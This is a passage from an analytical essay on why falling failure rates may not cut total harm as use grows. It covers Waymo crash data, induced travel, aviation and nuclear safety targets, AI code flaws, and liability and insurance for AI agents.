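Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contact, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo corrects for this underreporting by raising the human injury rate by almost half. Without the correction, its 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent and the break-even ratio would fall from 4.6 to 2.8.

Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by reading the description of each robotaxi incident and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 22 per cent of the 736 incidents from all companies. These judgements are subjective, and only 64 of the crashes they kept involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent above the human rate, based on two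 crashes.

The choice of streets also affects the human benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues' estimate for the IIHS is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. This fivefold difference is a concern, but the two sources also count Waymo's crashes differently. Both find that Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers in the city, by 90 per cent in Waymo's analysis and 76 per cent in the IIHS's.

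The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a car "safe". The average is still the right standard for total harm if driverless cars replace a typical mix of drivers. Comparing driverless cars only with newer cars, which have better safety equipment, makes little difference to the result. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than recent models.

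The p_h in the formula refers to the people who actually stop driving, and they may not be typical drivers. Waymo says its service is comparable to human ride-hailing, so many of its trips probably replace trips by Uber or taxi drivers. It also says no public data exist for calculating those drivers' crash rates across a wide range of outcomes. If they crash half as often as the average driver, an 82 per cent reduction becomes 64 per cent and the break-even ratio falls to 1.8. If robotaxis mostly replace people driving home from bars, the ratio is higher than 4.6.

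Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. This cannot explain the whole gap, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. But the empty miles count as new use. If a robotaxi drives half a mile empty for every mile it carries a passenger who would otherwise have driven, the empty miles alone bring M ÷ R to 0.5.

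Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, says the question is open and argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. IIHS president David Harkey says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Both comparisons exclude freeways and other robotaxi companies, which publish little or nothing about their mileage.

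Within those limits, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile, because two different ways of handling unreported crashes give similar estimates of the reduction. The exact size of the reduction is much less certain, and the break-even ratio is very sensitive to it.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about one fatal crash. Waymo had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

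Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Cars twice as safe would average three, but human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time by luck. A fleet that halved the risk of death would need to drive more than a billion miles to have a good chance of showing it. This is why Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths.

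The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but not certain, because fatal crashes more often involve high speeds and the comparisons leave out the fastest roads.

### How much new travel

A car that drives itself gives its owner reasons to travel more, because the owner can work or sleep on the way or send the car on an errand alone. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) measured this effect before such cars were on sale by giving 43 households in the Sacramento region a chauffeur for one or two weeks. The chauffeur drove one of the household's cars for up to 60 hours a week and would run errands in it. The researchers tracked each household's travel before, during and after this period.

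Miles travelled by car rose by 60 per cent on average. Nearly half of the added miles came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car, mostly to pick someone up or to return home. Without these trips, the increase was 33 per cent. Retired people's households travelled 121 per cent more. Participants who were elderly or had disabilities described large improvements in their lives, such as being able to go out at night.

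If driverless cars replaced all of a household's driving and added 60 per cent more, M ÷ R would be 0.6. With an 80 per cent lower crash rate than human drivers, the household's crashes would fall by 68 per cent (1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32). A crash rate only 37.5 per cent lower would keep the number of crashes the same. More traffic also raises the risk for everyone else on the road, but that effect would have to be very large to cancel the reduction.

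The experiment may overstate the increase, because the chauffeur was a novelty and cost the household nothing beyond the usual fuel, tolls and parking. Robotaxi passengers also pay for every trip, which discourages extra travel. On the other hand, two weeks is too short for a family to respond to easier commuting by moving further from work. The households were more affluent and much better educated than the region as a whole, and the increase ranged from 3 to 700 per cent. In an earlier trial in the San Francisco area, 13 participants had a chauffeur for a week, and the chauffeured car's mileage rose by 82 per cent, compared with 114 per cent in Sacramento. *How might travelers behave with privately-owned AVs?* (Brenneis, 2019) treats the San Francisco trial as a possible worst case.

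The amount of new robotaxi travel that would cancel the safety gain depends on how much driving the robotaxis replace. If they replaced 1 per cent of a city's driving and crashed 82 per cent less often, new robotaxi travel equal to 4.6 per cent of the city's driving would cancel the gain. Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes only if total driving grew by over 80 per cent, which it considers unrealistic, but this is the wrong comparison because it ignores how much driving is replaced. On the Sacramento evidence, it still seems unlikely that new travel would reach 4.6 times the driving replaced.

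Less is known about which trips robotaxis replace. During the chauffeur weeks, use of public transport fell by 70 per cent, ride-hailing by 55 per cent and cycling by 38 per cent. Teoh and colleagues list the relationship between robotaxi and ride-hailing mileage as a subject for future research and warn that added traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit.

### Deploying early or waiting

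In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), published by the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked whether regulators should allow driverless cars on the road if they were only slightly safer than human drivers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises two of their 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of American travel after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

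Kalra and Groves reasoned that self-driving cars learn from experience, so wide use makes them safer sooner. Early deployment saved more lives in the long run in every scenario they examined. They did not recommend allowing the cars on the road as soon as they beat the average driver, because a bad crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company.

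New travel matters most at the start of the early scenario. When cars are only 10 per cent safer, about 11 per cent more travel would cancel the safety gain (a break-even ratio of 0.11). If their owners travelled 60 per cent more, as in Sacramento, deaths from their travel would rise by 44 per cent (1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44). Later gains could still outweigh this if the cars improved as quickly as the scenario assumes. RAND says its model does not predict the pace of adoption or improvement, which the user supplies.

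Events have departed from the early scenario. Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020, though Waymo opened a public robotaxi service in Phoenix that year. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, less than 0.01 per cent of what Americans drive in a year, so they must have saved few lives so far.

When the cars came into wider use, they were also much safer than RAND's early scenario assumed. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The reduction is now 82 per cent, after 38 times as many miles. The methods have changed and Waymo has moved into new areas, so its software may have improved more than these two figures suggest. But the figures give little support to the idea that cars must be on the road in large numbers before they become safe,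 since a small fleet and simulation were apparently enough.

Backlash stopped some self-driving companies but not the industry. Uber's programme ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. General Motors' Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

The argument for accepting a barely safer car therefore matters much less in practice for Waymo now. But delay still leads to more injury crashes, even when its purpose is to make the cars safer. At the rates Waymo reports, its cars avoid about 3,100 injury crashes for every billion miles they take over from average drivers.

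### Infant seats on aircraft

A stricter safety rule can increase total harm if it leads people to choose a more dangerous alternative. American airlines let children under two travel on an adult's lap, which is less safe in a crash or severe turbulence than a child seat. If a rule required child seats, many families would need to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead.

Suppose a seat prevents one death per 10 million infant flights, while driving the same trip carries a 1 in 500,000 risk of killing the child. A rule requiring seats for infants on planes would then cause more infant deaths than it prevents if more than about 5 per cent of families switched to driving. Driving would also put the parents and any other children at risk.

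In 2003 the paediatrician Thomas Newman and two colleagues estimated that requiring safety seats for children under two on planes would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the United States, and that the benefit could disappear if 5 to 10 per cent of families drove instead. The Federal Aviation Administration decided against a requirement in 2005, citing the danger of the roads. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had long asked for one and doubted that so many families would drive. Both agencies accepted that the seats protect children, but they disagreed about how many families would drive to avoid paying for an extra seat.

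The same calculation applies to rules for AI. Suppose a robotaxi crashes 80 per cent less often than the drivers it replaces, and a new requirement cuts its crash rate by a tenth but raises fares. If more than 2.4 per cent of passengers go back to driving themselves, total crashes increase. The margin is small because the robotaxi was already much safer than human drivers. For an AI system only slightly safer than people, or one used mostly for new tasks, a strict rule is much less likely to backfire.

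### The formula applied to software

Evidence outside transport is weaker, but the code studies allow a rough calculation. If the suspicious patterns in the pull requests in Kraishan's study were real flaws in similar work, the break-even ratio would be about 0.6.

The 27 per cent share of new work in Anthropic's staff survey amounts to 0.37 new tasks for each replaced one, which would leave total flaws about 14 per cent lower. GitHub commits, however, grew 2.7-fold. Even if agents had taken over every old commit and made all the additional ones, there would be 1.7 new commits for each replaced one, and total flaws would rise by 70 per cent before subtracting any old flaws that AI repairs.

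Neither calculation is reliable, because agents may get easier work than people, and commits and tasks are different units. But software has a much smaller margin than driving, since agents' measured advantage over people is smaller and output is growing much faster.

### Where replacement does not reduce harm

AI adds harm when it takes over work that people or older systems did more safely. Suppose the harm per passenger mile is 100 for a human-driven car, 20 for a driverless car and 10 for a bus. Switching to a driverless car reduces harm by 80 per mile for someone who used to drive and increases it by 10 for someone who used to take the bus. Driverless cars would then increase total harm only if they replaced more than eight passenger miles by bus for every one by human-driven car, which could happen in a city where few people drive.

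People may also keep doing the task. In the chauffeur experiment, households with other cars cut their use of those cars by 53 per cent, so they still did much of their own driving. If a household that used to drive 100 miles a week now drives 30 and travels 130 in a driverless car, the driverless car has replaced 70 miles of driving and added 60 miles of travel. With an 80 per cent lower crash rate for the driverless car, the household's expected crashes fall by 44 per cent. They would fall by 68 per cent if the driverless car covered all 160 miles, and rise by 12 per cent if the household still drove its original 100 miles and used the driverless car only for the extra 60.

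An average failure rate can also miss new kinds of failure, such as the Cruise car dragging a pedestrian. A fault that affects a whole fleet at once could be far worse. Waymo's cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, so a faulty software update that caused 500 injury crashes in a day would cancel the benefit of about 160 million miles of driving. The published comparison pools every software version since driverless service began, so a dangerous new version would hardly change the average until it had done a lot of damage.

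## Aviation's targets for the total number of accidents

By the early 1990s, flying was very safe per flight, but the accident rate had almost stopped falling while traffic kept growing. About 1.5 airliners were destroyed per million jet flights worldwide, roughly the same rate as 15 years earlier. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) warned that traffic growth alone would raise the number of accidents.

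Five years later, the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, led by Vice President Al Gore, gave the American government the same warning. Its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) cited Boeing's projection that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015 unless the global accident rate fell.

Later traffic figures show that the projection was reasonable. *Safety Report 2015* (2015), from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, gives 98 accidents in 2014, or 3.0 per million departures, which implies about 33 million departures. At the old rate of 1.5 destroyed aircraft per million flights, that much traffic would have meant about 49 destroyed aircraft a year.

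The accident rate fell, so the crashes did not happen. Flightglobal's *Airline Safety & Losses* (2016) put the global rate for 2015 at one fatal accident per 5 million flights, or about seven in a year with 33 million departures. That figure excludes the losses of a Germanwings airliner and a MetroJet airliner, which Flightglobal assumed were deliberate. The comparison with 49 is rough because fatal accidents are not the same as destroyed aircraft.

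The number of accidents also depends heavily on how an accident is defined. ICAO counted 98, almost two a week, but most of them killed nobody. A limit on the total therefore has to specify which accidents it includes.

### A fivefold lower rate in the United States

American airlines had 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures when the commission reported. The rate had dropped steeply between 1950 and 1970 and then stayed flat for two decades. Officials expected annual passengers to increase from just over 500 million to more than 800 million over the next ten years. If flights grew as fast as passengers and the accident rate stayed flat, there would be about 60 per cent more fatal accidents. The GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, warned in 2000 that commercial aviation accidents could reach nine a year by 2007.

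After two crashes in 1996 killed a total of 340 people, the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, set a goal of zero accidents. According to Arkansas Online (2007), the Gore commission considered it more realistic to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent, and wanted this done within ten years. Meeting that goal would also have lowered the total number of fatal accidents. With 1.6 times as many flights and a rate one fifth as high, there would be 0.32 times as many fatal accidents, a fall of about two thirds.

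*A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) describes several separate safety efforts that government and industry already had under way. In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that the government's programme concentrated on problems behind just over three quarters of the fatal commercial accidents of 1988–1997. Fully solving all of these problems would therefore have achieved most of the targeted 80 per cent cut, but partial solutions would have fallen well short.

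Whether the programme reached its goal depends on the measure. In October 2007 Arkansas Online reported a 65 per cent fall in fatal crashes over the decade. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports an 83 per cent fall in "fatality risk" between 1998 and 2008. Fatality risk weights each crash by the share of people on board who die, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and a crash that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. It combines the failure rate with the stakes, whereas a count of fatal crashes rises by one whether a crash kills one person or two hundred.

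If both figures had covered the same flights, the average share of people killed in a fatal crash would have halved. But the figures cover slightly different years, and there are so few crashes that one crash can change either figure by several percentage points.

### Europe's limit on the number of accidents

The European Commission's *European Air Traffic Management Master Plan* (2009), part of a programme to modernise air traffic control called SESAR, set an absolute target. The plan forecast that annual flights would grow by 73 per cent, from 9.2 million in 2005 to 16 million in 2020. The number of accidents and serious incidents caused by air traffic management was not to rise over the same period. According to the plan, this requires safety per flight to improve threefold by 2020 and tenfold in the longer term. In 2005 the Commission had already announced political goals of tripling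 capacity and improving safety tenfold.

*2020 Foresight*, by Fowler, Perrin and Pierce, explains the threefold figure as the square of a 1.73-fold increase in traffic. The number of possible collisions grows with the square of traffic, as clashes between AI agents do. The square of a threefold increase is 9, which is close to the Commission's factor of ten.

The squares are correct, but "per flight" is misleading because they apply to each encounter between aircraft. If traffic triples and nothing else changes, each flight has three times as many others to collide with, so its risk triples. Since there are also three times as many flights, total collisions rise ninefold. To bring the total back to its old level, air traffic control has to make each encounter nine times safer. The risk per flight would then be one third of its original level, not one ninth.

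| | Traffic up 73% | Traffic tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Possible encounters | 3 times as many | 9 times as many |
| Improvement per encounter that keeps total collisions constant | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Fall in risk per flight that keeps total collisions constant | 42% | 67% |
| SESAR's safety goal | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| Total collisions if risk per flight really fell by that factor | Down 42% | Down 70% |

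Taken literally, the goals per flight are much stricter than a promise of no additional accidents. Perrin told Airport Technology that people had long debated what the tenfold target meant, and that it did not mean a tenth as many accidents. In practice, officials took it to mean keeping the number of accidents stable as traffic grew. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which manages the programme, also states its target as no increase in the yearly number of fatal accidents to which air traffic management contributed, however much traffic grows.

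The square rule covers only a small part of aviation risk. Brooker (2007) notes in *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges* that two of 89 fatal accidents to commercial jets in a decade were mid-air collisions. If those two grew with the square of traffic and the other 87 in proportion to it, tripling traffic would raise the total from 89 to 279. To cancel the increase, aviation as a whole would need to become about 3.1 times safer, or slightly more if runway collisions are also assumed to grow with the square, while collisions alone would require a ninefold improvement.

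Fowler and colleagues also report that making existing air traffic equipment more reliable would achieve far less than the required improvement. Air traffic control mainly removes dangers that would exist without it, just as an airbag protects people in crashes it did not cause. Someone who examined only an airbag's malfunctions would conclude that cars are safer without one. Most of the improvement therefore had to come from equipment that does more, such as software that detects conflicting flight paths much earlier. In 2007 the SESAR consortium's own assessment listed many such tools but did not conclude whether together they would meet the target.

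Europe never tested the target at the traffic level it was designed for. Europe had only about 11 million flights in 2019, roughly a fifth more than in 2005, and traffic then collapsed during the pandemic. At the 2019 level, each encounter needed to be only about 1.5 times safer. *Future challenges of safety* (2020), from Europe's Performance Review Commission, still predicted that just maintaining current safety as traffic rose would be extremely demanding.

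### Spending safety on capacity

Aviation also gives up some of its safety gains to fit in more flights. Aircraft above 29,000 feet once had to stay at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. Regulators cut the minimum to 1,000 feet after better instruments let aircraft hold their height more accurately. According to Brooker, such reductions are made mainly to get an operational benefit from better equipment. Drivers in Peltzman's account may likewise use a safer car to go faster.

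Regulators, unlike drivers, calculate the risk before they accept the trade. Planners estimate how likely a collision would be under a new rule and compare the estimate with a maximum. One international limit for mid-air collisions in controlled airspace is 1.5 fatal aircraft accidents per 100 million flying hours. Brooker describes how planners in Britain derived such limits by projecting past improvements in safety to a future year, so a new system had to be safer than the old one.

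Planners can calculate the risk from simple navigation errors fairly well, but human mistakes, such as a crew flying at the wrong height after misunderstanding a controller, are much harder to model. Brooker concludes that nobody can fully validate these models. Because the limit is one accident per 67 million hours, years of flying without a collision would be little evidence that it had been met.

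European planners partly avoid this problem by including serious incidents in their target, which gives them more events to count. For runways, the European ATM Master Plan online calls for 14 per cent more airport capacity with no more accidents than in 2005, so accidents per landing or take-off would have to fall by at least 12 per cent.

### How airlines became safer

Airlines used to learn mostly from crashes. In the late 1990s the FAA began to introduce programmes that let pilots, mechanics and controllers report their own mistakes without punishment, except for reckless or deliberate violations. In 2017, for example, an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. The crew reported the mistake and told investigators they had seen only the taxiway's lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the next crew could have been misled too.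 If the crew had feared for their jobs, they might have kept quiet and left the hazard in place.

One airline may see a particular problem only once a year, too rarely to recognise a pattern. A shared system therefore combines reports and flight data from 46 airlines and other operators that account for 99 per cent of American commercial operations. CAST uses the data to decide which dangers to work on first.

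The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) ranks accident types by fatality risk. It covers 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, with a combined toll equal to 13.9 full planeloads. System failures other than engine failures rank first, followed by loss of control in flight and then crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. A ranking by number of accidents would give more weight to hard landings and collisions at the gate, which are common but seldom kill many people.

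Airlines then apply a fix across their fleets. Terrain warning systems, which alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground, have almost eliminated this kind of crash among American passenger flights, according to the FAA. But pilots' reports later showed that the systems sometimes raised false alarms and that pilots were taking the warnings less seriously, much as Claude Code's users did with permission requests. Analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, and CAST developed two remedies. Reports of false alarms then fell, which helped preserve the benefit of the original fix.

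By 2018, CAST's members had adopted more than 100 such measures, mostly without waiting for a new regulation. Earlier, the Gore commission had praised Boeing for planning to modify the rudders of hundreds of 737s before the government could complete a rule requiring the change.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from these methods, because the FAA is describing its own programme and also credits new aircraft and regulation. Figures from Airbus suggest that new aircraft mattered a great deal. The newest generation of jets has a very low accident rate, but that rate barely fell in a decade. Part of the improvement in the overall rate therefore came from airlines retiring older aircraft, which they can do only once for each generation.

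### Deaths per flight and total deaths

*Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) provides the longest record of airline safety. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, when flying was almost 40 times safer. The risk of dying on a scheduled flight fell by about half every decade, according to Werfelman's (2024) summary of the study.

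Air travel grew almost as fast as the risk per trip fell. Brooker notes that it typically doubled every decade, and twice as many trips at half the risk produce the same number of deaths. Individual passengers became much safer over the 20 years to the mid-2000s, but airline deaths still averaged about 1,100 a year and fell only slowly over the longer term. In 2014 ICAO counted 904 deaths, the most in five years, largely because of two Malaysia Airlines flights.

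Global averages also hide large differences between regions. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000) calculated that someone who took a random American domestic jet flight every day would fly for about 19,000 years on average before dying in a crash, a risk of about one in 7 million per flight. The Gore commission noted that accident rates in some parts of the world were at least ten times the American rate. If traffic grows fastest in those places, the global rate can rise even as flying gets safer everywhere.

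On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. No crash of an American airliner had killed so many since 2001, and none had killed more than a few since 2009. In June an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad and killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. Such rare events sometimes cluster by chance, so two disasters in one year do not show that flying has become more dangerous.

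Collecting incident reports lowers the accident rate only if someone has the job of acting on them. After the Washington collision, the National Transportation Safety Board found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024, about twice a month. Data that could have prompted a change had existed for years, but the FAA did not close the helicopter route until after the crash.

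The collision also shows how crowding raises risk at a single airport. When jets and helicopters share the same airspace, the number of possible encounters grows in proportion to the number of jets multiplied by the number of helicopters. If both increase by 20 per cent, possible encounters increase by 44 per cent.

### A larger fleet of nuclear reactors

Nuclear power has the same problem with rates and totals. A common international target for existing plants is at most one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If every reactor just met that target, 100 reactors would average one such accident a century, and 5,000 would average one every two years. To keep the average at one a century, each of the 5,000 would have to be 50 times safer, with at most one accident per 500,000 years of operation.

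The historical record is worse than the target. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the major accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores. That is one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of the five melted at Fukushima after the same tsunami, so the rate of accidents is lower, at one per 6,700 reactor-years. Newer designs should do better, but accidents are so rare that the rate for any one design is mostly an engineering estimate.

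The harm from each accident can also grow with the size of the fleet. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors for safety checks, including those the tsunami had not touched. If a country gets most of its electricity from one reactor design, a fault found in one plant could force it to shut many others.

### Use that grows faster than flying

Aviation's success in keeping the total number of accidents from rising depended on slow traffic growth, which moderate improvements in safety could offset. Airbus puts long-term traffic growth at 5 to 6 per cent a year. At 5 per cent growth, the accident rate has to fall by 4.8 per cent a year to keep the total constant. Halving the risk every decade amounts to a fall of 6.7 per cent a year, which is more than enough.

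The table shows what faster growth would require if stakes stayed the same. The last column gives how many years aviation would need, at its average pace, to achieve one year's required fall.

| Growth in use in one year | Fall in failure rate needed in that year | Time at aviation's average pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 8 months |
| 50% | 33% | 6 years |
| 3-fold | 67% | 16 years |
| 6.7-fold | 85% | 27 years |

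AI use has recently grown at rates near the bottom of the table. Commits on GitHub rose 2.7-fold in a year and Google's token volume rose 6.7-fold, though harmful actions may have grown much more slowly than tokens. Even the rate of improvement in aviation's best decade would not have been enough to offset such growth. The 83 per cent fall in American fatality risk was equivalent to about 16 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take more than six years to offset a 3-fold rise in use.

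AI developers can also improve their systems much faster than airlines can. An airliner stays in service for decades, while a developer can replace a model for all its users within days. In the security tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by about a third per year for OpenAI's main models, several times aviation's pace. At that rate, total failures would stay constant if use grew by about 50 per cent a year, but would rise if use tripled. The tests covered only one set of short programming tasks, so other kinds of failure may be falling faster or slower.

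Some of aviation's methods suit AI well. Companies could pool reports of agents' mistakes, and they could fix every copy of a model in one update, whereas airlines took years to install their fixes. Ranking accident types would be harder. The American programme chose its priorities from ten years of crashes, and most of the aircraft types involved were still flying when the fixes arrived. A ranking based on ten years of AI failures would mostly describe models no longer in use. AI companies would have to rely on near misses and on records from the past few months, and check whether each new model had the same weaknesses.

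Fast growth also makes a limit on the failure rate go out of date sooner. Suppose a regulator reviews such a limit five years after setting it. By then, a system that has always just met the limit will cause 28 per cent more failures a year if use has grown by 5 per cent a year, and 243 times as many if use has tripled every year. With an absolute target like Europe's, the permitted failure rate falls automatically as use grows.

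## Liability, insurance and limits on the amount of use

A limit on total accidents influences a company only if the company loses something when it adds to the total. Liability law can impose such a loss by making the company pay for harm its AI agents do to others. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

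Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that both rules can make people careful, but only strict liability makes people who are deciding how often to act consider the harm they will cause even when careful. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver owes nothing for these accidents, so they may take a trip that is worth less to them than the danger it adds for others. Under strict liability, the driver goes only if the trip is worth more than the expected payments to victims.

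The same reasoning applies to a firm that runs many agents. Suppose it has 10,000 possible tasks, with values spread evenly from $0 to $10, and each failure does $1,000 of damage to a stranger. Without checks, one task in 100 fails, so the expected harm is $10 a task. An automated check costs $1 a task and cuts the expected harm to $3. Adding human review would cut the expected harm to $1 but raise the cost of checking to $6. The automated check alone has the lowest combined cost of checking and expected harm, $4 a task, so a court should accept it as reasonable care.

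| Rule | Care taken | Tasks | Harm to strangers | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 10,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| Negligence | Automated check | 9,000 | $27,000 | $13,500 |
| Strict liability | Automated check | 6,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |

The negligence rule prevents most of the harm by making the firm adopt the check. But the firm also runs 3,000 tasks worth only $1 to $4 each. After the cost of checking, these tasks earn the firm an average of $1.50 each and cost strangers $3 each.

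Under strict liability, users also have a reason to run more tasks as agents become more reliable, because they bear the losses, as in the full-price formula. Suppose better agents halve the remaining harm to $1.50 a task. Under the negligence rule, the firm still runs 9,000 tasks, so total harm halves to $13,500. Under strict liability, the firm adds 1,500 tasks, so total harm falls by only 38 per cent, to $11,250, which is still lower than under negligence.

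Courts could in principle treat excessive use as careless. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* notes that in practice they ask whether a driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth its risk. Shavell doubted that courts could decide how far a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. Limiting each firm's output would not be enough, because too many firms might enter the industry.

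Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their exposure. For example, a company might connect its systems to every supplier's agents if the suppliers had to pay for any damage. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the victim's losses and how careful each side was gives both sides the right incentive to limit their activity.

### Which rule applies to AI agents

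Courts usually apply strict liability to defective products and negligence to services. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, and that negligence may suit them better. If courts agree, companies that take reasonable care with the most autonomous agents will not have to pay for the extra harm that comes with more use. Some legal scholars want strict liability for AI harm in general. *Acting with AI* (2026) would instead base liability on how the person and the AI shared the planning, with strict liability mainly for AI that works as a simple tool.

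Outside product cases, courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake. Under this requirement, strict liability could apply to a dangerous use of AI while few firms had adopted it, then lapse once the use became common and did more total harm.

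Either rule is weaker when the injurer cannot pay or the victim is unlikely to sue. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives both problems as reasons to regulate safety directly. A start-up with $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, even if its agents do $50 million of damage, so it has reason to count only 2 per cent of the harm when it decides how many agents to run.

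### How insurance changes use

Insurance can make heavier use more expensive, but it also removes the fear of a large loss. Suppose an agent costs $2 a task to run, and one task in a million causes a $1 million loss that the firm must pay. The expected loss is $1 a task, but a firm that the loss could ruin might treat the risk as a $3 cost, which brings the full price to $5 a task. If an insurer takes over the risk for $1.20 a task, the full price drops to $3.20. The table assumes a price elasticity of 1.

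| Firm | Full price of one more task | Tasks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, fears the loss | $5.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Insured, pays $1.20 a task | $3.20 | 1,563 | $1,563 |
| Insured, pays a flat yearly premium | $2.00 | 2,500 | $2,500 |
| Uninsured, ignores the loss | $2.00 | 2,500 | $2,500 |

For the cautious firm, insurance raises use and total harm by 56 per cent, even though the failure rate stays the same. With a flat premium, both rise 2.5-fold, because an extra task doesn't raise the premium until the insurer next reviews it. But if a firm ignores the loss, perhaps because it would go bankrupt before paying, compulsory insurance at $1.20 a task cuts its use and expected harm by 37 per cent.

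Insurers can also lower the failure rate. Their methods include deductibles, premiums based on each customer's risk, monitoring and refusing to cover careless firms (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Insurance reduces failures only if these methods outweigh moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when somebody else pays. Trout, who works at the AI insurer AIUC, expects insurance to help most with catastrophic risks, although policies typically exclude them. He therefore proposes requiring a few major AI developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together.

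Policies on sale vary in what they cover. The Cowbell policy for small American firms covers an agent that exceeds its authority. A policy that the Canadian firm Armilla launched with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025 covers losses when a model performs worse than initially expected. This cover depends on the failure rate, so a firm whose agents did ten times as much work at the same rate would have ten times as many failures but might have no claim. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover.

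How an insurer calculates the premium matters as much as what the policy covers. Insurers often base business liability premiums on revenue or payroll. If a firm's AI agents took ten times as many actions but its revenue and payroll stayed the same, its premium would not rise unless the insurer also checked how much the agents did.

### Pay-per-mile car insurance

Car insurance has long had the same problem, because similar drivers pay nearly the same premium for 5,000 miles a year as for 50,000. Brookings' *The Impact of Pay-As-You-Drive Auto Insurance in California* compares this to an all-you-can-eat restaurant. Economists have forecast that charging by the mile would reduce driving. Next 10's *Auto Insurance Rates* (2019) cites two forecasts for California, a fall of 8 per cent and a fall of 9.0 to 9.8 per cent. Ferreira and Minikel (2012) predicted a fall of 5.0 to 9.5 per cent for Massachusetts.

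Trials have found smaller effects. In a Minnesota experiment, researchers gave households a budget, charged them 5 to 25 cents a mile and let them keep what they did not spend. *Mileage-Based User Fee Demonstration Project* (Buxbaum, 2006) reports "measurable, but small reductions in driving". Households that could drive less did so even at low prices, and higher prices reduced their driving only a little further. In Texas, volunteers who earned money for driving less cut their mileage by an average of 5 per cent, according to *North Central Texas Pay-As-You-Drive Insurance Pilot Program* (2009). Volunteers may be unusually willing to change their habits.

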